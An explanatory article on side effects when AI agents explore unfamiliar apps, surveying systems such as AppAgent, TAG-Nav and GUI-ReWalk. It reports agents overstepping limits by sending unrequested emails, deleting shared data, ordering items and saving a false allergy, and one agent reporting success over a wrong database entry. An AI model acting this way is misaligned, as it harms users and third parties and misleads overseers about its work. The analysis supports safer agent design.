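# Side effects of self-directed exploration when agents learn new applications

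## Why agents explore software before using it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its screen, by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. Google suggests using its models for data entry, website testing and comparing prices across shops. When an agent meets an unfamiliar application, it has to work out what the controls (anything on screen that a user can operate, such as a button, icon, switch, link or text field) do. Some developers have the agent do this in an exploration phase, before any user gives it a task. The agent tries the controls, watches what happens and writes app notes, which are a document, map or memory that it consults during later tasks. AppAgent, a phone agent, is the best-known design of this kind. A recent one, *UI-KOBE* (2026), explores phone apps by itself and keeps a graph of the screens it reached and the actions that lead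 from one to the next.

Most applications have no practice mode, so when an agent presses a button just to learn what it does, the button works as it normally would. A side effect here is an unrequested change that exploration makes to a device, account, data or person. Many side effects are trivial, such as a list that is now sorted by date. Others follow from a consequential action, meaning one that is hard or impossible to reverse or that affects other people, such as a payment or an email to the whole office. Researchers have seldom measured the side effects of exploration directly. Most of what they know about agents' mistakes comes from runs in which the agent had a task to do. Those runs differ from exploration because a task gives the agent a reason to leave most controls alone.

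### What the agent receives and what it can do

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes a loop that Google's models also follow. The model receives a screenshot and responds with an action, such as a left click at a given pixel position. The developer's program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model stops returning actions or the program reaches its limit. Claude has 17 actions. A few only observe the screen or wait, such as taking a screenshot or zooming in on a region, and most of the others click, drag, scroll, press keys or type. One moves the cursor without clicking, which is useful because many desktop programs show a short label when the cursor rests on an icon. Google's list for Android phones includes taps, long presses, typing, dragging and "go back", but no hovering, because a finger has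 no cursor. "Go back" returns to the previous screen without undoing anything the agent did in the meantime.

The agent does not always check the screen between actions. Claude can send several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, and the developer's program runs them in order. Because one batch can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to check before each action in the batch. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result.

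Many agents get a text description of an application as well as a picture of it. One such description is the accessibility tree, a structured list of controls, with names and roles, that software exposes to agents and to screen readers (programs that read the screen aloud for blind users). According to MDN's reference page *Accessibility tree*, an entry can hold a name, a description, a role and a state. W3C's standard *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* gives the example of a menu item whose entry shows that it is enabled and leads to a sub-menu. An agent can learn this without interacting with the software. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude both the tree and screenshots of a web page.

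However, the tree can be incomplete or missing, depending on the platform and the application. This is partly why Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, a set of 300 test tasks for agents on computers, phones and the web, ran their main experiments on screenshots alone. Losing that kind of information hurts exploration in particular. Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, had an agent explore a private copy of GitLab, a website for storing and managing program code, and counted the distinct functions it found in 2,000 actions. With access to the page's underlying structure, the agent found 77.2% as many as people had found on average in an hour. With screenshots only, it found 59.0% of people's count for the visible screen.

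### Why unfamiliar software causes trouble

Developers train these models largely on trajectories, which are recorded sequences of screens and actions. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the agents of the time were trained on around a hundred digital environments. That leaves out nearly all software, including the programs companies write for their own staff. The missing knowledge can be visual, such as what the unlabelled icons in a toolbar mean, or a matter of convention, such as when a program requires a drag where every similar program requires a click. Agents also lack some knowledge that no screenshot could supply. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions entry points hidden deep in an app, settings that appear only after the user changes something else, and large buttons that turn out to be advertisements.

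Liu and colleagues tested agents in two programs: Tableau, a charting tool that rarely occurs in training data, and MiniWord, a word processor the team wrote with odd layouts and pictorial icons so that knowledge of similar programs would help as little as possible. The best of five agents built on 2025 models completed 5% of the tasks in Tableau and 6% in MiniWord. The team then let an agent built on a small open model explore each program before trying the tasks. That model had solved nothing in either program on its own, but with the skills collected during exploration and some helper tools, it completed 25% of the tasks in Tableau and 37% in MiniWord.

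Agents have improved a great deal since. In tests that Shen and colleagues published in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of tasks on average, compared with 77.3% for people, and three leading models beat people on Linux. The team built the applications for 180 of the 300 tasks, so the agents are very unlikely to have seen those exact programs before, although most imitate familiar services such as online shops and banks. Performance is still uneven, and on iPhones the best agent reached only 41.7%, compared with 75.2% for people. Anthropic's guide still warns that reliability "might be lower" with niche applications.

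Exploring first apparently does not always help. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, gave a Gemini model notes that it had written while exploring. Its success rate across three sets of Android tasks was 71.4%, compared with 74.7% without notes. The gap is about as large as the variation between runs with notes, so it suggests no gain rather than harm, plausibly because the model could already do three quarters of the tasks. Exploration should help most where the model starts with little knowledge of the application, as in MiniWord.

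What an agent learns about an app also goes out of date when the app changes. Han and colleagues compared old and new versions of 20 popular apps and found that only 44% of 176 tasks kept the same sequence of steps after an update. The graph that *UI-KOBE* builds has the same problem, and a major redesign means repairing it or exploring the app again. An organisation that relies on app notes should therefore expect to repeat the exploration from time to time, and to face the risk of side effects each time.

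### A shared team calendar

Suppose nine colleagues share a calendar application that their employer had made for them. It has only ordinary features. An agent is about to explore it on a phone, using one colleague's account. The screen has five controls along the top.

| Control | What a newcomer might guess | What a press does |
|---|---|---|
| Bell icon | Shows recent notifications | Turns off event reminders on this phone |
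| Paper-plane icon | Opens a form for writing a message | Emails the week's schedule to the other eight members at once |
| "Invite" | Shows who belongs to the team | Opens a form; the form's Send button emails an invitation and gives the recipient access to the calendar |
| "Clear" | Empties the search box | Deletes every event in the week on display, for the whole team |
| Settings gear | Opens the settings | Opens the settings, where one switch changes the colours on this phone and another changes the time zone for the whole team |

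Every guess in the middle column is reasonable, but three would seriously mislead an agent. Text labels are no safer than icons, because "Clear" is legibly labeled and is still the worst of the five to get wrong.

### Four ways to learn an application

The agent could try the application's controls and observe what happens. This works on any application, with or without a manual, and shows how the current version behaves, including any changes from a recent update. It is the only one of the four methods that needs neither helpful labels nor a person who already knows the answer. However, Liu and colleagues concede that an agent with a fixed budget of actions may not discover rare or deeply nested functions, and Han and colleagues note that an exploring agent mostly misses content that depends on being logged in or on who the user is.

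An agent could learn about an application through read-only inspection, without operating any control meant to change something, such as by reading the text on screen, looking through the accessibility tree, or resting the cursor on an icon where the device has a cursor. If the programmers of a calendar app named its paper plane icon "Email schedule to team", the agent can find out what the icon does without pressing it, but if they left the name blank, the agent has only the picture to interpret.

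An agent could read instructions instead of exploring. The agent in *VLAA-GUI* (2026) can search the web for a short tutorial when it is unsure how to proceed. The paper's rationale is that a screenshot shows the interface but often leaves the procedure implicit. Searching suits well-documented features of well-known programs, but nobody has posted a tutorial for the nine colleagues' calendar, and a page in the company handbook may describe a version from two years ago.

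The agent could also learn by watching a person. Any of the nine people could record a trajectory of an ordinary morning's use, and they would already know to avoid "Clear". But the recording would cover little beyond what that person happened to do, and someone would have to make one for each application. Han and colleagues consider this too expensive for the many apps that few people use.

Agents still make mistakes when they explore software before using it, but the developer can choose where and when those mistakes happen. Liu and colleagues observed agents without prior knowledge of a program getting stuck in loops of wrong actions, or resorting to trial and error, in the middle of their tasks. If an agent skips exploration and starts work with only what it has read, this guesswork happens in a live account while a user waits.

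### The central difficulty

When an agent presses a control to learn what it does, it also causes the effect. The calendar has no preview, so the agent can confirm that the paper plane icon sends an email only by sending one, and by then eight people have received it. A press teaches the agent most when it could not have predicted the outcome, and the controls with unpredictable outcomes include the harmful ones, so the most informative action can also be the most damaging. Some informative actions are harmless, such as opening the settings gear, which reveals a whole page of functions and changes nothing.

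In the GitLab experiment, Nica and colleagues compared a simple program that only followed links with an agent that could also fill in forms and create things. On a fresh copy of the site, with no users and no projects, the link-follower found 5.8% of what people find in an hour and the agent found 76.4%. Most of GitLab's functions appear only after somebody has registered a user or created a project. On a copy already full of projects, the link-follower did better, finding 89.5% to the agent's 80.4%. These are single runs on one application, but they suggest that an explorer that changes nothing misses very little in a well-stocked account and nearly everything in an empty one.

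An agent can learn more from an account that already contains data, but such accounts usually belong to real people. A developer can instead create an account just for exploration, which holds no real person's data, and abandon it afterwards. This account normally starts empty, so the agent has to create events, send invitations and so on before there is much to learn from.

### Where the effects land

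An agent checks what a press did by looking at the next screenshot, which shows the screen state, meaning what is visible at that moment. The application state is all the data behind the screen, on the device and on the provider's servers. Lee and colleagues describe the local part on an Android phone as databases, stored files and settings files.

An application's screen can look right even though the application has not saved the result properly. Shen and colleagues list this among the most common errors in their tests. In their imitation bank, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. These agents were carrying out tasks, not exploring, but an exploring agent also relies on screenshots and has no intended result to compare them with.

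The agent in *MobileExplorer* (2026) explores briefly in the middle of a task. It tries a control, records what it finds, goes back as many steps as it went forward, and compares a fingerprint of the screen with one it took at the start. If the two differ too much, it returns to the phone's home screen and repeats its earlier steps. This sensible precaution keeps the agent from getting lost, as its designers intended, but it can miss changes to the application's state. For example, if the agent presses a paper plane icon that sends an email from the calendar, the calendar looks the same afterwards and the fingerprints match.

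The effect of a change to the application state depends on which machine holds the data. The bell's setting and the choice of colours are stored on the phone. The events, the membership list and the team's time zone are part of the server-side state, which the provider holds. Resetting a device does not restore this state. "Clear" therefore empties the week on nine phones, though the agent touched only one. The paper plane's effects reach further, because it sends emails to inboxes that the calendar's provider may have no power over.

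How much an agent cannot see varies by platform, which is partly why Wu and Yang (2026), in *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk*, want researchers to treat web, phone and desktop agents separately. Experimenters tend to avoid depending on servers they don't control. Lee and colleagues dropped the Instagram and Walmart tasks from one of their test sets because remote servers control those apps and would have made results unstable. Shen and colleagues wrote their own bank and shop so that they also control the server-side data. Their Linux machines start from a snapshot, a saved copy of a whole virtual device that the experimenters can restore later.

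Someone could also have an agent explore the nine colleagues' calendar on a virtual phone and restore a snapshot afterwards. This would turn the notification bell back on and bring back the old colours, but the week's events would still be missing, and anyone the agent had invited would still have access. Changes that remain in an account or device after exploration ends are called its residue. Here, nearly all of the residue is on a server that the snapshot didn't include.

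## How an exploration phase works, step by step

*AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an exploration loop that several later designs have modified. The researchers worked at Tencent and built their phone agent on GPT-4.

### One pass through AppAgent's loop

Exploration begins when a person names the app and gives the agent a goal, such as changing the team's time zone in the nine colleagues' calendar. The agent learns by attempting it. The goal largely determines which controls the agent touches. It can also make a consequential action almost certain, because an agent learning to invite someone will probably invite someone.

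Next, the program labels the screenshot. Android supplies a file that lists the controls on the screen, and the program lays a semi-transparent number over each one, so that the model can reply "tap 5" instead of estimating pixel coordinates. Without any notes, GPT-4 completed only 2.2% of tasks when it had to give coordinates, compared with 48.9% when it used AppAgent's simpler set of actions. But *AppAgent v2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later version, reports that the model can get confused when a control already contains a number. In a calendar, for example, an agent trying to select the fourth of the month might tap the control labelled 4, which could be "Clear".

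The model then chooses one action, such as a tap, a one-second press, a swipe or some typing. Most side effects arise here.

After the action, the program takes a second screenshot, and the model compares it with the first to work out what the control did. This comparison cannot detect effects that don't show on the screen. The model records its conclusion in a note on that control. If the agent uses the control again later, the model revises the note, so improving a note may involve sending a second email or deleting a second item.

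When a page seems unrelated to the app's main purpose, such as an advertisement, the agent stops exploring it and uses Android's "back" function. Going back doesn't undo anything the agent has already done, and it can add a side effect. For example, some email apps save a half-written message as a draft when the user leaves it.

The loop ends when the model determines that the task is complete, or after 40 steps. An agent that does not detect that it has finished may continue and send the same invitation twice. On later tasks, GPT-4's success rate rose from 48.9% without the notes to 73.3% with them.

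### Whether AppAgent has rules against sending, buying or deleting

Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on ten apps: Gmail, Telegram, Twitter, Google Maps, YouTube, Spotify, Yelp, Temu, Clock and Lightroom. Users can message other people through Gmail, Telegram and Twitter, and can buy goods on Temu. Yet the paper contains no rule against sending, buying or deleting during exploration.

The prompts, the written instructions that the program gives the model, have no such rule either, as far as the published copies show. A developer's article on Tencent Cloud reproduces two of them from AppAgent's code. The exploration prompt contains the task, a summary of past actions and four possible actions, and it requires the model to give an observation, a thought, an action and a new summary. The note-writing prompt requires the model to describe a control's general function and leave out particulars,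 such as the name of the person whose chat the control opened. The article shortens the descriptions of the four actions and omits some other prompts, so it is good evidence, but not proof, that AppAgent had no such rule.

The setup guide that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) published with the code describes exploration as running "without any intervention from humans". The standard setup uses a real Android phone connected by cable, and the guide suggests an emulator (a virtual phone running on a computer) for people without an Android device. It recommends letting the agent explore a broader range of tasks and checking the notes for accuracy, but it doesn't warn about what exploration might change. The project's web page, Tencent's *AppAgent* (2023), has recordings of the agent exploring Gmail and X (formerly Twitter).

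Any restraint therefore had to come from the person who wrote the goal or from GPT-4 itself. Someone who followed the guide on their everyday phone would probably have let the agent explore while signed in to their accounts. None of this shows that the agent did any damage.

### Reviewing each action

According to the setup guide, AppAgent reflects on its previous action. Li and colleagues describe such a step in detail for the second version. After each action, the model receives the two screenshots and the task, and chooses one of four verdicts.

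| Verdict | The model's judgement | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Back | The action was wrong | The agent returns to the previous screen and notes what the control does |
| Ineffective | The action achieved nothing | The model writes no note |
| Continue | The action did not do what the agent expected or advance the task | The agent notes what the control does and carries on |
| Success | The action advanced the task | The agent notes what the control does and carries on |

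The program also adds irrelevant actions to a "useless list" and shows the model that list before its next choice, which should reduce repetition. If the agent presses the calendar's paper plane and judges the action irrelevant, the other eight people may receive one email instead of several. But the review comes after the press, so it cannot prevent the first email.

The most worrying verdict is "ineffective." Pressing the paper plane icon sends an email but leaves the calendar looking the same, so the model could judge the press ineffective and write no note. A later agent would then have no warning about that icon.

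The second version can also find icons that are missing from Android's list of controls by searching the screenshot. Li and colleagues point out that the agent can't tell from the screenshot alone whether an icon responds to touch, so it has to press the icon to find out.

Li and colleagues added a safety check to the deployment phase, in which the agent carries out users' tasks. If the next step involves a password, a payment or another private matter, the agent hands control to the user, who completes the step and then lets the agent continue. They describe no equivalent for exploration, and the exploration prompts they print, in abridged form, do not include one. They ran the agent on an emulator. *EchoTrail-GUI* (2026) added a critic model that evaluates exploration trajectories, again after the agent has taken the actions.

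### Letting a model write the goals

In AppAgent, someone has to think of every goal. *GUI-explorer* (Xie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to generate the goals instead. The model receives a screenshot and a list of the app's main screens, which the program takes from a file that every Android app contains. A screen name such as "PaymentActivity" indicates that the app can take payments, even if the agent hasn't found that screen yet.

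The prompt calls for realistic, specific tasks that use all of the app's features, including editing and sharing. Its sample goals include posting "Great content!" as a comment on a video and liking the top comment on another. Xie and colleagues' example for a music player is sharing the most played song to an Instagram Story. A person who writes a goal like this for AppAgent has at least asked for the post, but here nobody has asked for it, so the post is a side effect even when the agent does exactly what its goal requires.

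The agent pursues one goal for up to 30 steps. From the screen where it ends up, the model proposes up to ten more goals. The agent explores these depth-first, following the first goal and everything that branches from it before trying the next. Before each new goal from the same screen, the program restores the earlier state. Branching stops at a depth of five, which in principle allows more than 100,000 goals per app. The actual runs must have been far smaller. Xie and colleagues report a little over 1,300 notes from 46 apps, about 28 per app, but not how many actions the agent took to produce them.

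Aiming at every feature appears to make the agent more successful. An agent without exploration succeeded 16.7% of the time on a set of tasks in two apps. Exploration with goals based on screenshots alone raised this to 22.2%, and adding the list of screens raised it to 33.3%. This gives a developer a reason to keep "PaymentActivity" on the list.

GUI-explorer writes its notes from pairs of screenshots, as AppAgent does, but first discards any pair that looks nearly identical, assuming the action failed. The model therefore doesn't have to describe taps that did nothing. Like the "ineffective" verdict in AppAgent v2, this filter also discards evidence of actions that changed the application's state with little or no visible change on the screen.

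Xie and colleagues tested how much the second screenshot helps on 500 samples from 43 apps, counting a description as correct if it contained at least half of the keywords that experts had chosen. GPT-4o usually described a control correctly from the screen before the press alone, with 18.2% of descriptions wrong. Adding the screen afterwards reduced this to 13.4%, removing about a quarter of the errors. The model was also given the task that the press belonged to, which made the control's function easier to infer. With the pictorial icons of a program like MiniWord, descriptions based on the first screenshot would probably be less accurate, and the second screenshot would help more. Some descriptions were wrong even with both screenshots, so some app notes will mislead the agent that relies on them.

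### Scoring an explorer by what it finds

Researchers usually compare explorers by coverage, or how much of an application each one finds. The GitLab experiment by Nica and colleagues, which compared how many functions the agent and people found, comes from a benchmark called UIExplore-Bench.

This kind of score rises whenever the agent finds a new function and never falls, whatever the agent did to find it. An agent would gain as much from deleting a project to see what came next as from opening a help menu. This is harmless on a private copy of GitLab. But tuning an agent to maximise coverage there trains it to press whatever it has not pressed before, which could do damage if the developer then lets it explore real accounts.

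Coverage is also weak evidence that the agent found the parts people use. A more practical test, used by a system from October 2026, is whether the system's map includes the screens that users' tasks require.

### TAG-Nav's walks

Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Graphs Are Maps*, built TAG-Nav to learn where things are in an app without any goal. Its map is a graph of screens and actions, as in *UI-KOBE*, with near-identical screens grouped together. DroidBot, a testing tool from 2017, built similar maps. TAG-Nav builds its own as follows:

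1. The program resets the app to its first screen and begins a walk. It makes up to 1,000 walks per app, each with at most five steps forward.
2. It identifies the controls on the screen and compares the screen with those already on the map. Two screens match if both their pictures and their layouts are similar enough.
3. In about 70% of walks, it tests controls one at a time. It operates a control that it has not yet tried on this screen or on a matching one, records where the action led, goes back and checks that it has returned. It can complete up to 15 of these cycles in a walk.
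4. If it cannot confirm that it has returned, even after trying to recover, the walk ends.
5. In the remaining walks, it chooses actions at random.

TAG-Nav tests images first, then scrolling, swiping and cards, then everything else. In the shared calendar, it would probably press the bell, the paper plane and the gear before "Invite" or "Clear". After each press, it would go back, find the calendar looking as it should, and count the return as successful, even though the presses would have turned off reminders on the phone and emailed eight people.

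The five-step limit makes it harder for the agent to complete some long procedures by accident, such as checking out in a shop, but the agent can still use a control on the first screen in one step. Effects can also build up over many walks. Amazon keeps a signed-in shopper's basket on its servers, so an item added in one walk would still be there hundreds of walks later.

Orsini and colleagues published the number of walks and forward actions for six apps, leaving out resets and the steps that undo an action. The last column shows how many tasks in their later test had a target screen on the resulting map.

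| App | Walks | Forward actions | Screens stored | Tasks with target on map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 869 | 3,166 | 415 | 20 of 24 |
| Amazon | 804 | 2,440 | 287 | 8 of 17 |
| YouTube | 638 | 2,174 | 229 | 9 of 15 |
| Clock | 994 | 3,990 | 93 | 6 of 9 |
| Settings | 148 | 510 | 94 | 7 of 9 |
| Calendar | 209 | 655 | 50 | 5 of 10 |
| Total | 3,662 | 12,935 | 1,168 | 55 of 84 |

The program took the most actions in Clock, even though Clock is one of the simplest apps, and it needed about 43 actions there per stored screen. In Settings it needed about five, and the map still contained the targets of seven of the nine tasks. Exploring a small app for a long time evidently adds few new screens, while every extra action could cause a side effect.

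### What the map was worth

A model turns each stored screen into a short record of what the screen is for, which tasks it serves and how to reach it. The model leaves out loops, retries and detours, which makes the record easier to follow but a poor guide to what the explorer did to the account. When a user gives the agent a task, the program finds the most suitable record and adds it to the agent's instructions as plain text.

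Orsini and colleagues tested the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max on 84 tasks. They also compared TAG-Nav's map with maps from random exploration and from people exploring by hand.

| Source of the map | UI-TARS: tasks completed | Qwen: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 44 (52.4%) | 50 (59.5%) |
| Random exploration | 54 (64.3%) | 54 (64.3%) |
| TAG-Nav | 49 (58.3%) | 60 (71.4%) |
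| People | 59 (70.2%) | 56 (66.7%) |

Both models did better with TAG-Nav's map, but with only 84 tasks the gains could be due to chance. If the map made no difference, a gap at least as large would appear about 38% of the time for UI-TARS and 8% of the time for Qwen. UI-TARS did better with the random map than with TAG-Nav's. The random and human rows are slightly less reliable because the test program sometimes supplied the wrong map, though both models still gained from these maps when the researchers left out the affected apps. In the table, only UI-TARS's gain from the human map is too large to attribute to chance.

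Two further results suggest that these models did not mainly need more exploration. When the researchers kept TAG-Nav's choice of destination but replaced its routes with routes from people, Qwen's success rate rose from 71.4% to 79.8%. In a separate test, UI-TARS completed 41 of 80 tasks with a short handwritten manual for each app, 39 with TAG-Nav's full records, and 35 with no help. Those differences, too, are small enough to be chance, but the manual required no automated exploration.

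### Stopping before the final action

The test did not require either model to finish a task. For "set an alarm for 7am", a model succeeded if it reached the screen for creating an alarm. For "clear browsing history from the last hour", it had to open the right dialog in Chrome and stop before tapping "Clear data".

Orsini and colleagues left the last action out of the test for a practical reason. Many tasks share the same route through an app and differ only at the end, so the route is the part worth storing. If the test had included the last action, a model could have failed because it struggled with a date picker, and that failure would have been weak evidence about the map. The last action is also where an agent is most likely to send, buy or delete something, which is partly why the researchers left such actions out. The notes likewise describe how to reach a screen but contain no instruction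 to take the irreversible step.

This restraint applies to the test and the notes, but not to the exploration that produced them. TAG-Nav's published rules for choosing an action depend on the type of control and whether the program has tried it before, with no exception for buttons that send or delete. During exploration, the researchers relied on dedicated test devices and disposable accounts to contain the effects.

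### How many controls each strategy presses

Suppose the agent returns to the calendar's main screen after every press. An agent with the goal of changing the team's time zone might open the settings gear, find the right switch and never touch the other four controls. A breadth-first explorer, which tries everything on one screen before going deeper, presses each of the five controls once, so it is certain to empty the week. An explorer that picks controls at random and keeps no record needs 11.4 presses on average to try all five. By then it will have pressed "Clear" and sent a round of email an average of 2.3 times each.

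Published budgets show a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues used five test tasks for most apps, so exploring with one goal per task would take at most 200 steps per app. TAG-Nav, which mixes breadth-first and random walks, averaged 2,156 forward actions per app. Zhang and colleagues argue that goals save steps by keeping the agent on the controls that matter. But the saving depends on having few goals. In GUI-explorer, the first ten goals allow 300 steps. Each of them leads to ten more, and those 100 further goals allow another 3,000 steps.

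The number of presses also doesn't measure their effects. To complete its task, an agent with a goal fills in the address, writes the message and presses Send, while a random explorer may open the same form many times without ever entering a valid address. A few dozen goal-directed steps could therefore reach more people than hundreds of random ones, particularly when a model writes goals such as posting a comment. None of these teams reports counting the messages its explorer sent, the purchases it made or the settings it changed, so nobody can yet say which strategy does less damage per app.

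## What exploratory actions change

The trouble a side effect causes depends largely on where it occurs. Whoever uses a phone can usually change a setting back, but an email affects everyone who reads it and can't be taken back once they have. The table gives an example for each of five places.

| Where it lands | Example | Who is likely to notice | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device settings | Switching on airplane mode | The phone's user, when a call or web page fails | Yes, with one switch, but missed calls stay missed |
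| The application's local data | Saving a false allergy in a phone's medical information | Perhaps nobody until an emergency | Yes, in seconds, once someone finds it |
| The account on the server | Deleting a week of events from a shared calendar | Everyone who uses the calendar | Only if the provider or a colleague has a copy |
| Money and contracts | Placing an order | The account holder, from a receipt or card statement | Sometimes, if the seller accepts a cancellation or return |
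| Other people | Emailing a schedule to the whole team | The recipients, within minutes | No, though a second email can explain the first |

The easiest changes to reverse can also be the hardest to notice. Anyone could delete the false allergy, but it might stay on the phone for years because nobody has a reason to look.

### Device settings

*GUI-ReWalk* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system that explores phones and desktop computers to produce training data. Each run starts with a random walk, in which the program chooses with equal probability among the available types of action, such as a click or a scroll, and then picks a control at random. If the action is typing, a language model writes text that suits the field. After the walk, the model infers from the last screen what a user might want to do next, and the agent tries to do it. The agent can then move to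 a related app and start again, and it can install new apps if a task needs them. The dataset contains more than 50,000 tasks, with an average of 22.5 steps each.

Some of the agent's actions left the device changed for later runs. Lin and colleagues report that the agent switched on airplane mode and restricted network access for particular apps. Later runs then could not continue because they had lost their connection or because essential functions no longer worked. The researchers don't say how often this happened. They discuss it mainly as a loss of usable data and leave isolating critical settings to future work.

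Software testers had run into the same problem years earlier. Monkey, a tool that sends random taps and swipes to Android devices, switched on airplane mode, according to *Improving Dynamic Analysis of Android Apps Using Hybrid Test Input Generation* (2017). The testers wrote code to check airplane mode and Wi-Fi and restore them. This fix is easy to add, but it covers only the settings that someone thought to check, and Monkey reconfigured devices in other ways too.

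Some changes are harder to notice than airplane mode. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour by agents with harmless tasks, lists examples such as new firewall rules or different DNS servers (the machines that look up the addresses of websites). A computer with a weakened firewall works as usual, so its owner may never find out.

An agent can reach such settings even if the developer wants it to explore only one application. In *ScreenSearch*, Solodko and Wagle (2026) explored 11 desktop applications at Microsoft and collected 1,007,406 screenshots. Their program offered the agent only controls that belonged to the target application, but pressing one could still open a system dialog, a login window or a different application. They ran everything on virtual machines that they fully reset between runs, so a changed setting could not disrupt the next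 run the way it did in GUI-ReWalk.

### A false allergy in a phone's medical information

One of GUI-ReWalk's trajectories began on a page called "Your Information" in a phone's settings. The agent looked at the device details, returned to the main menu and opened the emergency information. In the medical section, it opened the allergies dialog, typed "Penicillin Allergy" and saved the entry. Lin and colleagues present this as a rare but meaningful case that shows how their method reaches screens missing from most datasets. That makes it useful as training data, and they don't indicate that the phone belonged to anyone.

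On a real person's phone, the entry would be a false medical record. Many phones can show this information on the lock screen so that a paramedic can read it when the owner is unconscious. A doctor who believed the entry would probably avoid penicillin and perhaps related antibiotics, and for some serious infections the alternatives work less well or have worse side effects. An agent that overwrote a real allergy in the same dialog could do more harm, because the doctor might give the patient a drug they are allergic to.

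GUI-ReWalk's language model writes text to suit the field, so an erroneous entry looks like something the owner would have typed. This makes the error harder to catch than a string of random letters, which any reader would dismiss.

Agents with a task can leave equally plausible errors. In *LegacyWorld*, Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 28 Windows tasks, many of them in software for clinics and offices. One agent added a patient to a dental practice's records, returned a believable summary and reported success, but the database contained the wrong insurance number. The researchers found the error by comparing the database before and after the run, then checking the differences against the change they had asked for. The same before-and-after comparison could also list what an exploring agent had changed.

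Between 0% and 36% of runs in that test left invalid or unintended results, depending on the agent. GPT-5.4 had the 0% rate, but it completed only one of the 28 tasks, so the rate is weak evidence of how carefully it would act if it got further into the software.

### Accounts on a server

In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled actions on 193 real websites by their consequences. "Safe" actions, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it, have no lasting effect. "Low" actions make minor, reversible changes that affect only the user, such as adding an item to a basket, changing the language or logging out. "High" actions, such as deleting an account or posting a public review, have significant or irreversible consequences, including those that affect others.

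Some of these labels would change for an exploring agent. A person who knows the password can log back in after logging out, but logging out can end the exploration for an agent that doesn't know it. Items the agent adds to a basket are easy to remove, but on a shared account, someone may order them first. Even the annotators couldn't always predict what a control would do. They pressed a control only when they were unsure about it, and could revise its label after seeing the result.

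Server-side changes outlast the session, and if the agent edits a public profile, strangers may see the new version before the account holder does. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* also lists changes to login status and to how an application stores passwords, which might go unnoticed until someone next tries to sign in.

### Money and contracts

A purchase usually takes many steps, but often one of them commits the buyer. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on live websites, relies on this. For each task, people identify in advance the final web request that would have an irreversible effect, and the test program blocks it before it reaches the site. The benchmark excludes tasks that its designers cannot control this way, and they acknowledge that the rest of the browsing can still have side effects.

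An exploring agent has no task, so nobody can say in advance which request will be the final one. It might open a shopping app to learn how the basket works and reach the payment page by pressing the largest button on each screen. If the app has a saved address and card, one more press could place the order.

Some commitments cost nothing at the time. Booking a test drive, which Zheng and colleagues label "high", is free, but a dealer may hold a car and a salesperson for someone who never intended to come. When a free trial turns into a paid subscription, the account holder pays, and might notice the charge a month later, when it is too late to cancel the first payment.

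### Other people

Messages and invitations are the clearest examples of changes that an agent can't fully undo once someone has read them. Deleting an invitation from the calendar may remove a person's access to it, but that person still knows what it said.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some idea of how often agents with a task affect others by mistake. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made at least one change that the user had not authorised, such as replying to the wrong message or notifying people about a meeting without being asked. In about half of those runs (7.6% of the total), an unauthorised change was visible outside the organisation, where the user's employer would have had little power to put things right. The percentages don't transfer to exploration, because the agents called the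 email and calendar functions directly instead of operating a screen, and the researchers had built a trap into every task.

### GUI-ReWalk's rules against logins and messages

Lin and colleagues tried to keep their agent away from accounts and other people. The prompt for proposing a follow-up task forbids anything that requires logging in, switching accounts or setting permissions. It also forbids messaging, emailing, posting on social media and sharing content. The prompt for moving to another app forbids logins, sharing and granting permissions, and the one for recovering from a failed task forbids logins, messaging and posting.

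All these rules apply to the goals the model writes. The random walk has no goal, and the published description of how it chooses actions contains no exception for a Send button. A walk that started in an email app could therefore send a message before the rule against messaging applied.

GUI-ReWalk's rules also have gaps. They do not mention purchases, and the model can choose the phone's settings as the app for its next task. The prompt for follow-up tasks also requires each task to include the final interaction that achieves the goal, whereas in the test that Orsini and colleagues designed, the model stopped before the last action. Under GUI-ReWalk's rules, opening the allergy dialog without saving would have counted as an incomplete task.

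The rule against logins probably does the most good. An agent that isn't signed in can't reach a person's saved card, contacts or shared calendar, so the rule covers much of the last three rows of the table. The rule has gaps, since a phone with a SIM card can send texts without a login.

This rule also reduces coverage the most, because many apps and websites keep most of their functions for users who have signed in. The agent still reached login pages from time to time, and Lin and colleagues discarded those trajectories to avoid exposing anyone's credentials. As a result, their data contains nothing about tasks that require signing in, and they concede that it may cover some applications incompletely. They don't report how much they lost. If the nine colleagues' calendar opened on a login page, the agent could do no damage there but would learn nothing about the five controls. Discarding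 a trajectory also deletes only the recording, so any changes the agent made before reaching the login page remain.

### What users report from ordinary use

People who use agents for ordinary tasks, rather than exploration, have reported changes in several of the same places. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on an analysis of 221 Reddit posts and interviews with 14 users of agents such as OpenAI's Operator.

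One user reported that an agent had ordered two items without telling them. Another lost all the footage from a long screen recording when an agent accidentally clicked the control that stopped it. A third asked a simple weather question, saw the agent start operating the computer, and wondered whether it was about to change the language. An interviewee who had tried an agent with a car's touchscreen worried that a wrong press could unlock the car or switch it off, though the study does not report that this happened.

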